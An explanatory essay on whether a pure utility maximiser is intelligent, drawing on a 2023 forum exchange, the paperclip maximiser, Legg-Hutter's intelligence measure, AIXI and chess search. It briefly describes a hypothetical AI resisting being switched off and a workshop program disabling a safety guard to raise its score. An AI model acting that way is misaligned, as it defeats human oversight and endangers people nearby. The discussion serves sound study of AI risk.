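# Is a program that only maximises utility intelligent? The dispute, and Turing's way round it

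## What is the disagreement about?

A utility maximiser is a program that assigns a number to each possible outcome of its actions and takes the action it expects to lead to the highest number. Economists and philosophers use the idea to model rational choice, and writers on artificial intelligence use it to model what a very capable machine might be like. They disagree about whether such a program, with no other limits on what it does, would count as intelligent. Some think it would be too crude to be called intelligent, while others think it could be the most intelligent thing possible. Still others think that deciding whether to call it intelligent would not resolve anything. They often cite the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test based on written conversation.

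### An exchange from 2023

Most of these positions appear in a short argument from June 2023. The computer scientist Boaz Barak posted an essay, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, on the blog Windows on Theory and on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. He reviewed the popular comparisons for AI and criticised most of them. He rather liked the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within its reach into paperclips. He thought it modelled its scenario well, but he considered the scenario unlikely because he doubted that highly intelligent entities would "monomaniacally pursue any particular goal". People have learned to spread their investments and take precautions, and he suspected that AIs would know this too. He compared using all of humanity's atoms for paperclips to burning all the fossil fuels in the earth for energy.

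A commenter on LessWrong objected to calling the paperclip maximiser "monomaniacal" or "fanatical", because doing so commits the pathetic fallacy, the mistake of reading human feelings into things that have none. The commenter compared the program to the rocket in an urban legend, in which somebody straps a JATO unit (a small solid-fuel rocket that helps heavy aircraft take off) to a car, lights it, and dies when the car hits a cliff. The rocket burns until its fuel runs out because it has no off switch, not because it is zealous about propelling itself. The commenter argued that a program whose code maximises utility will likewise do so by every means available to it, and that this is what makes it dangerous.

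The reply came in defence of the essay. Code that maximises a utility "without any constraints", its writer said, did not seem very "intelligent". This sceptic granted that people might manage to build such programs, but guessed that they would be "not very useful even before they become dangerous", as overfitting optimisers usually are. (An optimiser overfits when it fits its measured target so closely that it does badly at whatever the target stood for.)

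The critic first quipped that a program that only maximises utility would at least be "very rational", then argued seriously that refusing to call it "intelligent" was more anthropomorphism. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player. ChatGPT can converse moderately convincingly on any subject. An autonomous military drone might outdo any human operator at penetrating enemy defences and finding its target. The critic thought it does not matter whether these are intelligent, because people who call their work artificial intelligence are making such things or trying to, and Turing devised his test so that people could leave such "sterile debates" behind. The critic thought the questions worth asking about a machine were what it does and how.

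The sceptic then changed the argument, or perhaps only clarified it. The complaint was about usefulness and had little to do with the definition of intelligence. An optimiser without constraints or regularisation is like a gun without a safety. Someone might be able to build one, just as someone could connect nuclear weapons to an automatic launcher today, but nobody has to do anything so stupid.

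Both sides wrote quickly, and neither defined any terms. Much of the disagreement comes from that, so it helps to define the terms before considering the arguments.

### Utility, expected utility and the pure maximiser

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. An agent, in this sense, is anything that chooses among actions. It seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

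EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A pure maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and nothing else limits its choice.

Suppose a program runs a wire-bending machine in a small workshop. The day can end with a large batch of paperclips, which has utility 10, or a small batch, which has utility 2. The program can run the machine at normal speed, with a 60% chance of a large batch, or release the safety guard and run the machine faster, with a 90% chance.

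- Normal speed: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- Guard off: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

The pure maximiser releases the guard. Its utility function counts only the size of the batch, so it never weighs an injury to a worker's hand against the paperclips. Large utilities also don't indicate strong feelings. Multiplying both utilities by a thousand, or adding fifty to each, would not change the program's choice, because the two actions would still rank in the same order.

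The critic had a point about "fanatical", because the word adds nothing to a description of how the program chooses. It may still describe the program's behaviour accurately, but another commenter remarked that it would then describe some people too. Most transhumanists, who hope to transform the human condition through technology, want to fill the reachable universe with flourishing minds and would not waste a single solar system, the commenter said. The reply in defence of the essay was that the problem had always been optimising any goal to the extreme, not having a simple goal.

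Utility in this technical sense also differs from usefulness, which the sceptic treated as central. The workshop program gets the best score its utility function allows, but it is not useful to its owner, and any reasonable owner would unplug it.

Few existing systems are pure maximisers. Stockfish comes fairly close, since it scores positions and picks the move that leads to the best score it can find against strong replies. Language models are a poorer fit. When a reader of the forum essay *Too Many Metaphors* objected that current AIs have no utility functions in the technical sense, the person who had used the phrase agreed, and said they had used it loosely to mean the objectives on which developers train them. Such an objective can be a poor guide to what the trained system can do. Barak compared two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained to predict the next token (a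 word or piece of a word). By his rough conversion, the smaller model guessed the next token with probability 14% and the larger one with probability 17.7%, but accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%. It is therefore a little odd for the critic to list ChatGPT beside Stockfish, and deciding whether ChatGPT is intelligent would tell us little about pure maximisers.

### The paperclip maximiser

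The best-known example of a pure maximiser is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. An AI far more capable than any person has a utility function that counts only paperclips. It would stop people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and it would treat every source of metal and energy, including human bodies, as raw material. Barak distinguishes this AI from a factory system that follows an order too literally, though many people take the story to be about such a system. He calls the literal case King Midas, or the genie, in which the AI over-optimises a proxy, a measurable target that its users gave it in place of what they really wanted. The paperclip maximiser pursues a goal that has nothing to do with its makers' aims. By that division, the workshop program is a small King Midas, because the owner wanted paperclips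 and intact workers but specified only the paperclips. The sceptic's phrase "overfitting optimisers" also fits King Midas better than it fits the paperclip maximiser.

### What "without constraints" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and the thread moves among them without notice.

It can mean that the program has no limit on the time, memory or data it may use to choose. Such a program could work out the expected utility of every possible action before it moved, which no physical machine can do. If the workshop program had time to examine only one action, it might consider only normal speed and never discover the trick with the guard. The sceptic probably did not mean this, since the remark was about programs that people might build.

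It can also mean that the program has no side constraints and no regularisation. A side constraint forbids certain means, however much utility they would bring. If the constraint is "never release the guard", only normal speed is left, at 6.8. Regularisation is a penalty or stopping rule that keeps an optimiser from fitting its measured target too closely. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 points from any action far outside normal practice, where the program's estimates are less reliable. Releasing the guard then falls from 9.2 to 6.2, below normal speed. In the second message, the sceptic mentions regularisation by name and a gun with no safety, which suggests this reading.

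However, the designer could write the same penalty into the utility function, giving 7 to a large batch made with the guard off and −1 to a small one. The expected utility of releasing the guard is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−1), which is 6.2 again. The program behaves as before, but now counts as a pure maximiser. Whether a program is "unconstrained" in this sense therefore depends partly on how its designer wrote it, and we cannot tell from the word "maximiser" alone whether the program is reckless.

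Another comment on the essay's side conflated these two readings. It argued that even a superintelligent entity could not predict a chaotic future, and that under uncertainty one ought to regularise and not exhaust a resource that one may need later. Moving from a limit on prediction to advice about how hard to optimise requires a further premise. A maximiser with sound probabilities already includes the chance of needing the resource later in its expected utility. Extra restraint helps when the probabilities themselves may be wrong. The thread supplies something like that premise in a remark that uncertainty amounts to a possible shift between one's beliefs and reality.

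On the last reading, "without constraints" means that nothing inside the program checks the goal. The program cannot notice that batch size alone is a foolish thing to care about, and it cannot change the numbers. Barak leans this way when he expects AIs to realise the dangers of over-optimising. Loosemore goes further in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He dismisses as logically incoherent the machines in scenarios where an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-like intellectual ability, does terrible things despite friendly programming. He thinks that a real attempt to build one would most likely end with the machine detecting the fault in its design and modifying itself to become more stable and probably safer. A reader of Windows on Theory also doubted whether such over-optimisers would ever be self-aware enough to modify themselves and achieve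 the runaway growth that the scenario needs. On the other side, a LessWrong commenter suggested that some part of a system might understand prudence well while the system as a whole was guided by something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If it is right, a machine could be brilliant and never reconsider its goal of making paperclips.

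A single program can be free on one of these readings and bound on another.

| Program | Resource limits | Side constraints or regularisation | Able to revise its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal maximiser on paper | None | None | No |
| The paperclip maximiser as a physical machine | Yes | None | No |
| Stockfish in a timed game | Yes, the clock among them | None beyond the rules of chess | No |
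| A drone with a list of forbidden targets | Yes | Yes | No |
| The machine that Loosemore expects | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

The chess program Stockfish has to move before its time runs out. Within the rules, nothing stops it from pressing for the win, and it cannot question whether chess is worth winning. One person can cite it as proof that an unconstrained maximiser may be very clever, while another can reply that Stockfish is constrained. Both can be right, because they can mean different things by "unconstrained".

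### Four questions in one thread

The two commenters were also answering different questions. There were four: whether the word "intelligent" applies to a pure maximiser, whether such a program would work well, whether anyone would build one, and whether it would be dangerous. The sceptic began with the word and raised the other three questions in one further sentence. The critic replied mostly about the word. The sceptic fairly protested that the point had been usefulness, though putting "intelligent" in quotation marks tends to invite an argument about the word.

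Whether a machine can be built, whether it works, whether it is dangerous and whether it is intelligent are separate questions. In the legend of the rocket car, somebody built the car and it killed him, though it was useless as a car and nobody would call it intelligent. The chess program Stockfish exists, works superbly and threatens no one, but people can still dispute whether it is intelligent.

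"Works well" can mean that a program does well by its own utility function or that it does well by the people who built it, and the sceptic's reassurance depends on which is meant. If unconstrained maximisers fail at everything once they leave familiar conditions, they will be both useless and weak, and the sceptic is right that the uselessness would show up before the danger. But they will be useless and strong if they fail only at their builders' purposes, as in the paperclip case. The workshop program is already a small example of this, since it gets an excellent score but is useless to its owner and dangerous to anyone near the machine.

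Whether anyone would build such a program depends on the builders as much as on the machine. The sceptic's comparison with an automatic nuclear launcher assumes that people can see the stupidity in advance and decline to build it. But Barak observes in the same essay that, outside games such as chess and Go, people can rarely specify their objective precisely and end up optimising a proxy. Someone could therefore build a program that pursues the wrong target too hard without intending to. Barak answers that machine learning has well-understood remedies for this, including early stopping and regularisation. Whether they work can be tested by observation.

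The critic wanted to drop the question about the word "intelligent", and that seems right for the rocket car, since the driver dies whatever anyone calls the rocket. The question is harder to drop when reading Barak, because his forecast depends on the machines being "highly intelligent". If the phrase means only "very effective at reaching goals", he still needs a reason why effective machines would also be moderate, and he tries to give one by comparing them with prudent humans. If the phrase already includes prudence, then highly intelligent machines will by definition not turn the galaxy into paperclips, but the forecast no longer covers the effective but imprudent machine that worried the critic.

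## On which definitions is a pure maximiser intelligent?

Barak did not define "highly intelligent". Several writers who discuss pure maximisers roughly define it as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. By that standard a pure maximiser need not be intelligent, because it chooses by its own estimates and may achieve very little if those are bad.

Suppose the workshop program has misjudged its machine. It assigns a 90% chance to a large batch with the guard off, but the wire jams so often at that speed that the true chance is 5%. The program still releases the guard because it calculates an expected utility of 9.2. The true expected utility is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4, well below the 6.8 for normal speed. The program is still a pure maximiser, but its wrong estimate makes it bad at making paperclips.

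### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean the "capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis uses the word in this sense. He distinguishes intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers take rationality to cover which goals a person has. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says such a man could plan impeccably and so be very intelligent. He treats an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay in the same way.

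Bostrom chose this meaning because he wanted to predict what different systems would do. A system can fail any standard of prudence or morality and still greatly influence the world.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, describes the aim of his field similarly. He writes on the website Edge that AI researchers take a utility function as given and try to maximise its expectation. He also warns that a machine can become better at making decisions without making better decisions. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell's standard is the best program that a machine of limited speed could run, so it accounts for the machine's limits.

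The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what most definitions of intelligence have in common. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some 70 of them, from psychologists, AI researchers and others. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) condenses the common features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Many older definitions list particular abilities. One statement, signed by 52 experts, mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter leave out such lists because they regard intelligence as the effect of these abilities, and other abilities that people lack might have the same effect.

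Legg and Hutter's definition requires breadth, which Bostrom's phrase does not. Even with correct probabilities, the workshop program is good at only one job on one machine, so by their definition it has very little intelligence.

Ordinary English doesn't always follow these definitions. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post about a public debate on AI risk, grants that a paperclip maximiser might have overwhelming power to turn matter into paperclips, but adds that it would not be completely unreasonable to say that it is not "intelligent". The post interprets Russell as talking about machines that exert flexible influence over the future, and Mitchell as talking about being friendly or helpful. A pure maximiser could exert that influence without being friendly or helpful.

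### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula. They borrowed the setting from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward defines the goal, which can be winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins were heavily biased, an intelligent agent would notice after some rounds and change its guess.

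The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

and the terms mean the following.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
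- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program. Legg and Hutter assume a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because nobody can weight infinitely many equally, and because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits these numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. In a few environments the simple guess will fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and gives you one each time you say "yes", but shoots you at the thirteenth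 "yes". Saying "yes" that time was still the intelligent choice given what you knew, though a less intelligent person might survive by luck. Adding up the results over all environments limits the effect of such luck.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with three environments whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
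|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Middling | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Agent B scores 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.3375. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, though B does well in twice as many environments.

Legg and Hutter conclude that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on their measure, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and very badly in nearly all others. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations would score higher, because it picks up simple regularities almost anywhere. Stockfish would presumably do no better than Deep Blue.

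The paperclip maximiser is harder to score because the formula counts reward from the environment, while the maximiser pursues only paperclips. In the Two Coins Game, it would guess well only if that led to more paperclips, so it could score badly at a game it was able to play well. Legg and Hutter concede something close to this when they say that a more accurate framework would keep the goal system separate from the environment. A fair score would require keeping the maximiser's planning ability and replacing paperclips with the reward signal as its goal, which assumes that its goal and its planning can be separated.

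### AIXI, the maximiser with the top score

Before working with Legg on the measure, Hutter had described a theoretical agent called AIXI, which does the following.

1. It starts with every environment that a computer could simulate, each with the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each round it drops the environments that could not have produced what it saw, and adjusts the weights of the rest according to how probable they made it.
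3. For each action open to it, it works out every possible future in every remaining environment, assuming that it will go on choosing the best action later. It multiplies the total reward in each future by that future's probability and adds up the results.
4. It takes the action with the highest total, sees what happens, and returns to the second step.

In a simple example, AIXI has two buttons and only two environments to consider. In the simpler environment, which has weight 1/2, the left button always gives a reward and the right button never does. In the other, which has weight 1/4, the reverse is true. AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the simpler environment and presses right from then on.

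AIXI is a pure maximiser whose utility is total reward and whose probabilities come from the weights. It needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it. It gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score because the total it maximises at the start is the same weighted sum that defines the score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says that AIXI comes top "per definition". Legg and Hutter say the connection is no coincidence, since they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI.

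People who think a pure maximiser could be the most intelligent thing possible can therefore point to a precise sense in which it is, but they can't cite AIXI's score as independent evidence. Any support has to come from elsewhere, such as how well the formula fits the expert definitions and whether it ranks simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter's examples do come out in a sensible order. From lowest score to highest, they are an agent that acts at random, one that keeps a table, one that also remembers its previous move, and one that plans two steps ahead.

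Under this formula, a side constraint that forbids certain actions can only lower AIXI's score or leave it unchanged, because AIXI already picks the highest-scoring option. Harm lowers the score only in environments that reduce the reward for it.

### What if the reference machine changes?

Each universal Turing machine has, in effect, its own programming language, so a description that is short in one may be long in another. Suppose a second reference machine reverses the complexities in the small example, so that the weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Agent A now scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, and agent B scores 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.675. B now counts as more intelligent than A, although neither agent has changed.

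By a well-known theorem, switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described. But a change of only two bits, which was enough for the example, multiplies or divides a weight by four. If the fixed number were 100 bits, a weight could change by a factor of more than 10^30.

Hutter himself later proved, with Leike, that there is a legitimate weighting under which AIXI scores almost nothing (Leike and Hutter 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). They take AIXI's first action and describe an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then give this environment nearly all the weight and share the rest among the other environments. AIXI's score falls close to 0, and an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also prove that any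 behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score under some weighting.

The trouble affects AIXI's own choices as well as how we score it, because AIXI uses a weighting to choose. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" weighting, which gives a high probability to an environment where any departure from some fixed behaviour brings zero reward forever. In the two-button example, suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.1 each time and the right button would give 1. AIXI assigns only a 5% probability to the right button giving 1, and a 95% probability to it ending all rewards. Pressing right has an expected reward of 0.05 a round, so AIXI presses left. The left button gives 0.1 in both environments, so pressing it never shows which one AIXI is in, and AIXI keeps pressing it forever. One of Leike and Hutter's results is headed "Some AIXIs are Stupid",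 and in one of their cases AIXI correctly predicts only a third of the digits in a string of ones and zeros, which is worse than guessing.

This is the same problem as the misjudged wire machine, except that experience can't correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point a decade later, that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its starting weighting is bad enough.

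Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. One could insist on a machine that needs only a short program to translate to and from a standard one, but someone would have to choose the standard. Short translations don't clearly rule out dogmatic weightings either. For a weighting that makes AIXI stick to the fixed behaviour whenever that is expected to earn more than 1% of the possible reward, seven bits are enough to translate in one of the two directions.

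Leike and Hutter trace the trouble to a lack of exploration, because an agent that maximises from the start may never try the things that would correct it. They cite a partial fix, Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which has an extra rule that makes it explore. In the long run its average result, unlike AIXI's, approaches the best possible one whatever reference machine it starts with. But BayesExp is no longer a pure maximiser, since it sometimes takes actions that it rates as very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter aren't sure its guarantee is worth having, because an agent can also satisfy it by entering a trap where nothing it does matters much any more.

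The objection seems to refute the claim that the formula gives every agent one objective score. It is weaker against comparisons in which people choose the tasks openly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that the formula still works as a measure with a narrower set of environments, such as games. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the original is only a theoretical definition and tries to approximate it for real agents. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats Legg and Hutter's definition as one of several candidates, so the field has not settled on it.

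### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further than defining intelligence and propose what produces it. They argue that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In a complicated world, an agent maximising a single reward will need to see well, remember, and deal with other agents, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. If they are right, a strong maximiser in a rich enough world would not be crude.

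People easily confuse this with the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the four. Sutton proposed that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes the two ideas and gives axioms under which Sutton's holds. Someone could accept that every goal can be written as a reward and still doubt that pursuing rewards produces language.

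Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise something but deny that one number is enough. They say animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even if evolution selected only for reproduction, the animals it produced pursue many things. Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and colleagues about learning and imitation, and grant that maximising one reward can give rise to language, but they doubt that it accounts for the more complicated uses, such as persuading someone without losing their trust.

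They also have a mathematical argument. Suppose a program scores three plans on output and safety as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If it adds the two scores using any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the lopsided plans always gets at least 5 and the balanced plan gets 4, so the program never picks the balanced plan. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a program that ranks plans by their lower score would pick (4, 4) while still maximising a single number.

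Their example of a lexicographic ordering is harder to work around. This is a ranking in which one aim always comes first and the others only break ties. The workshop owner might refuse any added risk to a hand, however small, no matter how many paperclips it would gain. If a designer subtracts a million points for an injury, the program will still release the guard when the order is large enough or the risk is small enough. No fixed penalty can therefore give absolute priority to avoiding risks of any size.

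*Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further, arguing that maximising reward neither explains what we observe about intelligence nor helps us think about it. It also describes Bostrom's discussion of the paperclip maximiser as a variant of the same hypothesis. But Bostrom's claim is different. He says that an agent could be intelligent and want only paperclips, which could be true even if Silver and colleagues are wrong to say that wanting a reward could make an agent intelligent.

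### Is everything a maximiser?

A theory that explains so much as maximising might fit anything. For any object, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history of what the object did and 0 to every other history. By that function, the object has maximised its utility. A stone maximises the utility of lying where it is, and a person who dithers all afternoon maximises the utility of dithering. If every object counts as a maximiser, calling something a maximiser tells us nothing about it, including whether it is intelligent.

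The construction works, and a similar one works with beliefs in place of utilities. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any behaviour is the single best one for AIXI under some weighting. The utility here is ordinary reward, and strange beliefs alone make the behaviour best.

Decision theory can separate agents that maximise utility from those that don't only if we agree beforehand on what counts as an outcome. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) cites the theorems usually given as the reason for using utility functions, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and by Leonard Savage. They show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The axioms rule out preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, because no set of numbers for the three fruits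 fits those preferences. But someone could object that an apple swapped for a banana is a different outcome from an apple swapped for a cherry, and if we distinguish enough outcomes this way, we can find numbers that fit.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the agent's most recent experience. The claim that a program maximises a Markov reward could therefore be false. Suppose the workshop's owner doesn't mind whether the program uses steel or brass wire, so long as it uses the same wire morning and afternoon, and suppose the reward depends only on the time of day and the wire in use. The acceptable days are steel-steel and brass-brass, and the unacceptable ones are steel-brass and brass-steel. Each pair of days uses each wire once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the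 two pairs have the same total reward. The acceptable days therefore can't both have a higher reward than each of the unacceptable ones. If the reward may also depend on what happened in the morning, the task is easy to express.

Another way to make the word meaningful is to name the utility function first and then test whether it predicts the behaviour. One example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) is a mouse looking for cheese, with a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The method compares the mouse's behaviour with that of agents pursuing this utility at every level of competence, so a clumsy mouse can still count as wanting cheese. On the basic version of the measure, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can score as high as one that reliably finds it, though a change of sign would distinguish them.

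*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such definitions are too broad unless qualified. For example, a stone might count as craving cheese it can't reach. The 2025 paper concedes that the earlier one may already exclude the stone by proving that nothing can be goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect. It then raises harder cases, such as a mouse whose choices lead to different places with the same utility.

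When nobody has named a goal beforehand, it helps to ask how simple the goal is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system either as a device, by stating what output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating what it is trying to optimise. They then use Bayes' rule to work out, from its behaviour alone, how probable it is that the system is an agent. A preference for short descriptions gives no reason to call the stone an agent, because "it lies still" is already as short as any account of what it wants. It does favour calling Stockfish one, because "it tries to win at chess" predicts good moves in countless positions, while a list of its moves would be enormous. Agency is then a matter of degree, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that the underlying idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, leaves no fact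 about agency that is independent of the observer.

None of this is necessary when we can read the program. The critic on LessWrong was talking about code that maximises utility. If a programmer writes a utility function in advance, and the program searches for the actions that score highest on it, "maximiser" describes how the program works, and we can use that description to predict what it will do when conditions change. For example, if we change the figures in the workshop program so that normal speed has a 95% chance of a large batch, the expected utility of normal speed rises to 9.6, and the program will put the guard back on. We could not have predicted anything from the stone's utility function, because it was made up afterwards to fit whatever the stone did.

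## Does intelligence require limited resources?

On the first reading of "without constraints", a pure maximiser has all the time and memory it could use. Some researchers would not call it intelligent even if it could exist, because they think of intelligence as a way of coping with too little time and knowledge. People were arguing about this in connection with chess before any computer could play a full game.

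### Searching chess to the end

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could in principle play perfectly. It lists every move it could make, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. The machine then works backwards from the endings. It marks a position as won if it has the move and at least one move leads to a won position, or if the opponent has the move and every move leads to one. It marks draws and losses in the same way, and once it reaches the current position, it plays a move with the best mark.

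Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, also estimated how long this would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. This greatly understates the time, since 10^120 microseconds is about 3 × 10^106 years. In the course slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2025) estimates that machines are now about 10^8 times faster, which still leaves about 3 × 10^98 years.

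Shannon therefore gave his machine an approximate way of scoring positions. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for features such as weak pawns and freedom to move. The machine looks a few moves ahead and chooses the move that leads to the best score. A perfect player would not need these scores, because it would see every position as won, drawn or lost. Shannon imagined a game between two such players, Mr. A and Mr. B. They look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw, before anyone has moved.

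In January 1952 the BBC recorded a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, between Turing, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester computer analyse chess completely, but the computer would take thousands of millions of years to produce the result. He added that solving a problem means solving it within a reasonable time. Turing answered that the time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

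The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes this exchange in his introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering an objection about a machine that looks up its replies in a gigantic table. The exchange shows that Turing considered time a serious engineering problem. But neither speaker said in it that a machine able to finish the search would lack intelligence, and a practical obstacle to building a machine need not be part of the meaning of "intelligent".

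### What AIXI would need

The chess search would eventually finish, but no computer could exactly carry out the calculation of AIXI, the maximiser with the top Legg-Hutter score, even with unlimited time. AIXI has to work out which of all possible programs could have produced what it has observed. Some programs run on without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether a silent program will eventually print something. We could run all the programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have matched the observations so far, but another might match later, and we could never tell how much the total would still grow.

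In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter took some comfort in the idea that an algorithm could keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could ever be sure that it had. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that no algorithm can do this for AIXI in its usual form, which plans over an infinite future.

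Ties cause part of the trouble. If two actions are equally good, either will do, but the estimates of their value keep shifting by tiny amounts, and an algorithm may switch between them forever. It will stop switching if it requires the other action to look better by some fixed margin, but then it may settle on an action that is slightly worse. Hutter's original definition also considers only futures in which the observations never stop coming, and no finite run can confirm that they will continue forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by calculating the value of an action one step at a time. With both changes, there is an algorithm that anyone can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. Given enough time, the answer will be nearly the best, but nobody knows how much time is enough.

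Hutter had also designed a version with limits, called AIXItl. In outline, it works like this.

1. Someone chooses a maximum length for programs, l bits, and a maximum running time per round, t steps.
2. AIXItl goes through every possible proof of a chosen length. It keeps each program that it can prove never overstates the reward it can expect, and drops any that are longer than l.
3. In each round it runs every remaining program for t steps. Each program proposes an action and states an expected reward. A program that doesn't finish in time counts as stating zero.
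4. It takes the action that comes with the highest stated reward.

The computation needed to run the programs each round grows as 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, which is about a dozen typed characters, there could be about 2^100 programs to run. At a microsecond each, choosing a single action would take about 40 million billion years, and checking the proofs beforehand would take even longer. But AIXItl matches or beats every program within the limits, as long as we judge programs by the rewards they can prove they will earn. A program that quickly finds good moves but can't quickly prove how good they are might still outplay it.

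Hutter also considered limiting AIXI more directly, by restricting it to environments that short, fast programs can describe. For chess, this guarantees only that AIXI will beat players that search by brute force within a set time, and he observed that such players play very badly.

### Definitions with limits built in

Several definitions now include Newman's point about reasonable time. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in reaching goals. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to build up and compress useful internal structure within finite energy, time and memory. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has made the fullest argument for such a definition.

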